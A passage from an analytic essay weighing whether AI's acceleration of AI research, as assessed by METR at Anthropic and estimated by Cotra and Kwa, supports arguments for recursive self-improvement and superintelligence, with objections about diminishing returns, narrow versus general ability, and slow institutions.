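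The estimate depends on how one analyses the data. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later one look faster by comparison. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that someone who looked only at publicly released models could see one sudden jump and otherwise no change of pace. The case for a sustained acceleration relies on models that Anthropic hadn't released.

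Outsiders can't check the rest of the case. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. The redacted material included analysis of the bottlenecks that concern Thorstad. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

In its companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which applies when the company observes or expects that AI has doubled the pace of progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's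 public findings that Anthropic has already crossed the acceleration threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the redacted evidence.

Doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling the work of researchers. Cotra estimates how much more.

AI improves because developers use more training compute and find better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If progress doubles from two units to four while training compute still contributes one, better methods must contribute three. Finding better methods takes labour and experiments. If these matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery with the same computing power takes nine times as much labour, because the square root of nine is three. With less demanding assumptions, Cotra gets four to nine times as much. Faster progress also uses up easy discoveries sooner,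 so Cotra's final guess is about ten. Staff at Anthropic informally reported a figure of about twelve.

If Cotra is right, AI is already making researchers' labour ten times as productive, which strongly supports the first premise. But the calculation also illustrates Thorstad's point that returns shrink, since ten times the labour has only doubled the pace of progress. Doubling it again would take a further fourfold increase in labour, and more if the remaining ideas were harder. Any speed-up depends on the next models multiplying labour by that much. Cotra notes that extending the current trend leads to superintelligence within a year, but the calculation doesn't show that the trend will continue.

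Kwa, also of METR, tried to estimate the same effect from Anthropic's code output, which had grown eightfold. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and can partly substitute code for other work, then under a standard economic model their research output grows by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Kwa argued that output more than doubles under several such models, though others at METR disagreed.

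The weak point in the argument is what the extra code is for. Suppose every project needs fixed amounts of coding and other work. Even if coding took no time, researchers could finish only twice as many projects and would need only twice as much code. If they are producing eight times as much, either they are using code to replace other work, for example by testing ideas they would once have thought through, or much of the code adds little.

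OpenAI gave a similar warning in its September report. Its researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments, but the company expected a smaller speedup in overall progress because AI research has many potential bottlenecks.

Thorstad objected to the Turing example because we can't infer the rest of a curve from one part of it. The same objection applies to METR's findings at Anthropic, but they are much better evidence about the next few years because they cover the present rather than the early days of computing.

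### From AI research to everything else

The third premise has the least direct evidence. Chalmers says it is an open question how strongly different abilities go together. A machine could become extraordinarily good at programming but gain little skill at making peace or solving social problems.

Critics complain that people who expect superintelligence extrapolate from success in a few narrow domains to all domains without an argument. Yudkowsky and Soares give them some grounds in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?* They observe that AI is superhuman at chess, then ask what will happen when it is superhuman at science, social manipulation and strategy, and finally when it outperforms people at everything. These questions are reasonable, but "when" assumes that AI will reach these levels. Chess programs have been superhuman for decades without becoming any better at strategy outside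 chess.

AI research is a more promising starting point than chess because it produces other AI systems. Chalmers's weaker premise is useful here, since an AI that does this research but knows nothing about medicine might still build another that is excellent at it. It would need medical data, however, and some of that can come only from experiments on cells, animals and people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts faster progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology than in drug development or high-energy physics, where experiments are slow or expensive.

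The 2026 evidence on AI research has a similar limit. METR's estimate for Anthropic concerns well-specified tasks, and METR describes the link to broader ability as uncertain. When a task has a clear answer, developers can check an AI system's attempts automatically and train it on the successful ones. This is much harder for advice to a government, because it may take years to learn whether the advice was good.

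In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what AI can do.

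This second claim would matter even if all three premises were true, because they concern abilities, not what happens in the world. A machine might design a good drug in an afternoon, but trials would still take years, factories would have to produce it, and doctors would have to learn when to prescribe it. Hanson made a similar point about companies, which use better tools only where they can profit from them.

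The claim is less reassuring about harmful effects. A machine that breaks into a hospital's computers doesn't need the hospital's cooperation, whereas the hospital has to reorganise before it can benefit from a new machine. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* agrees that human institutions would lag behind and treats this as one of the main dangers. If the events of the last century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had about 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum.
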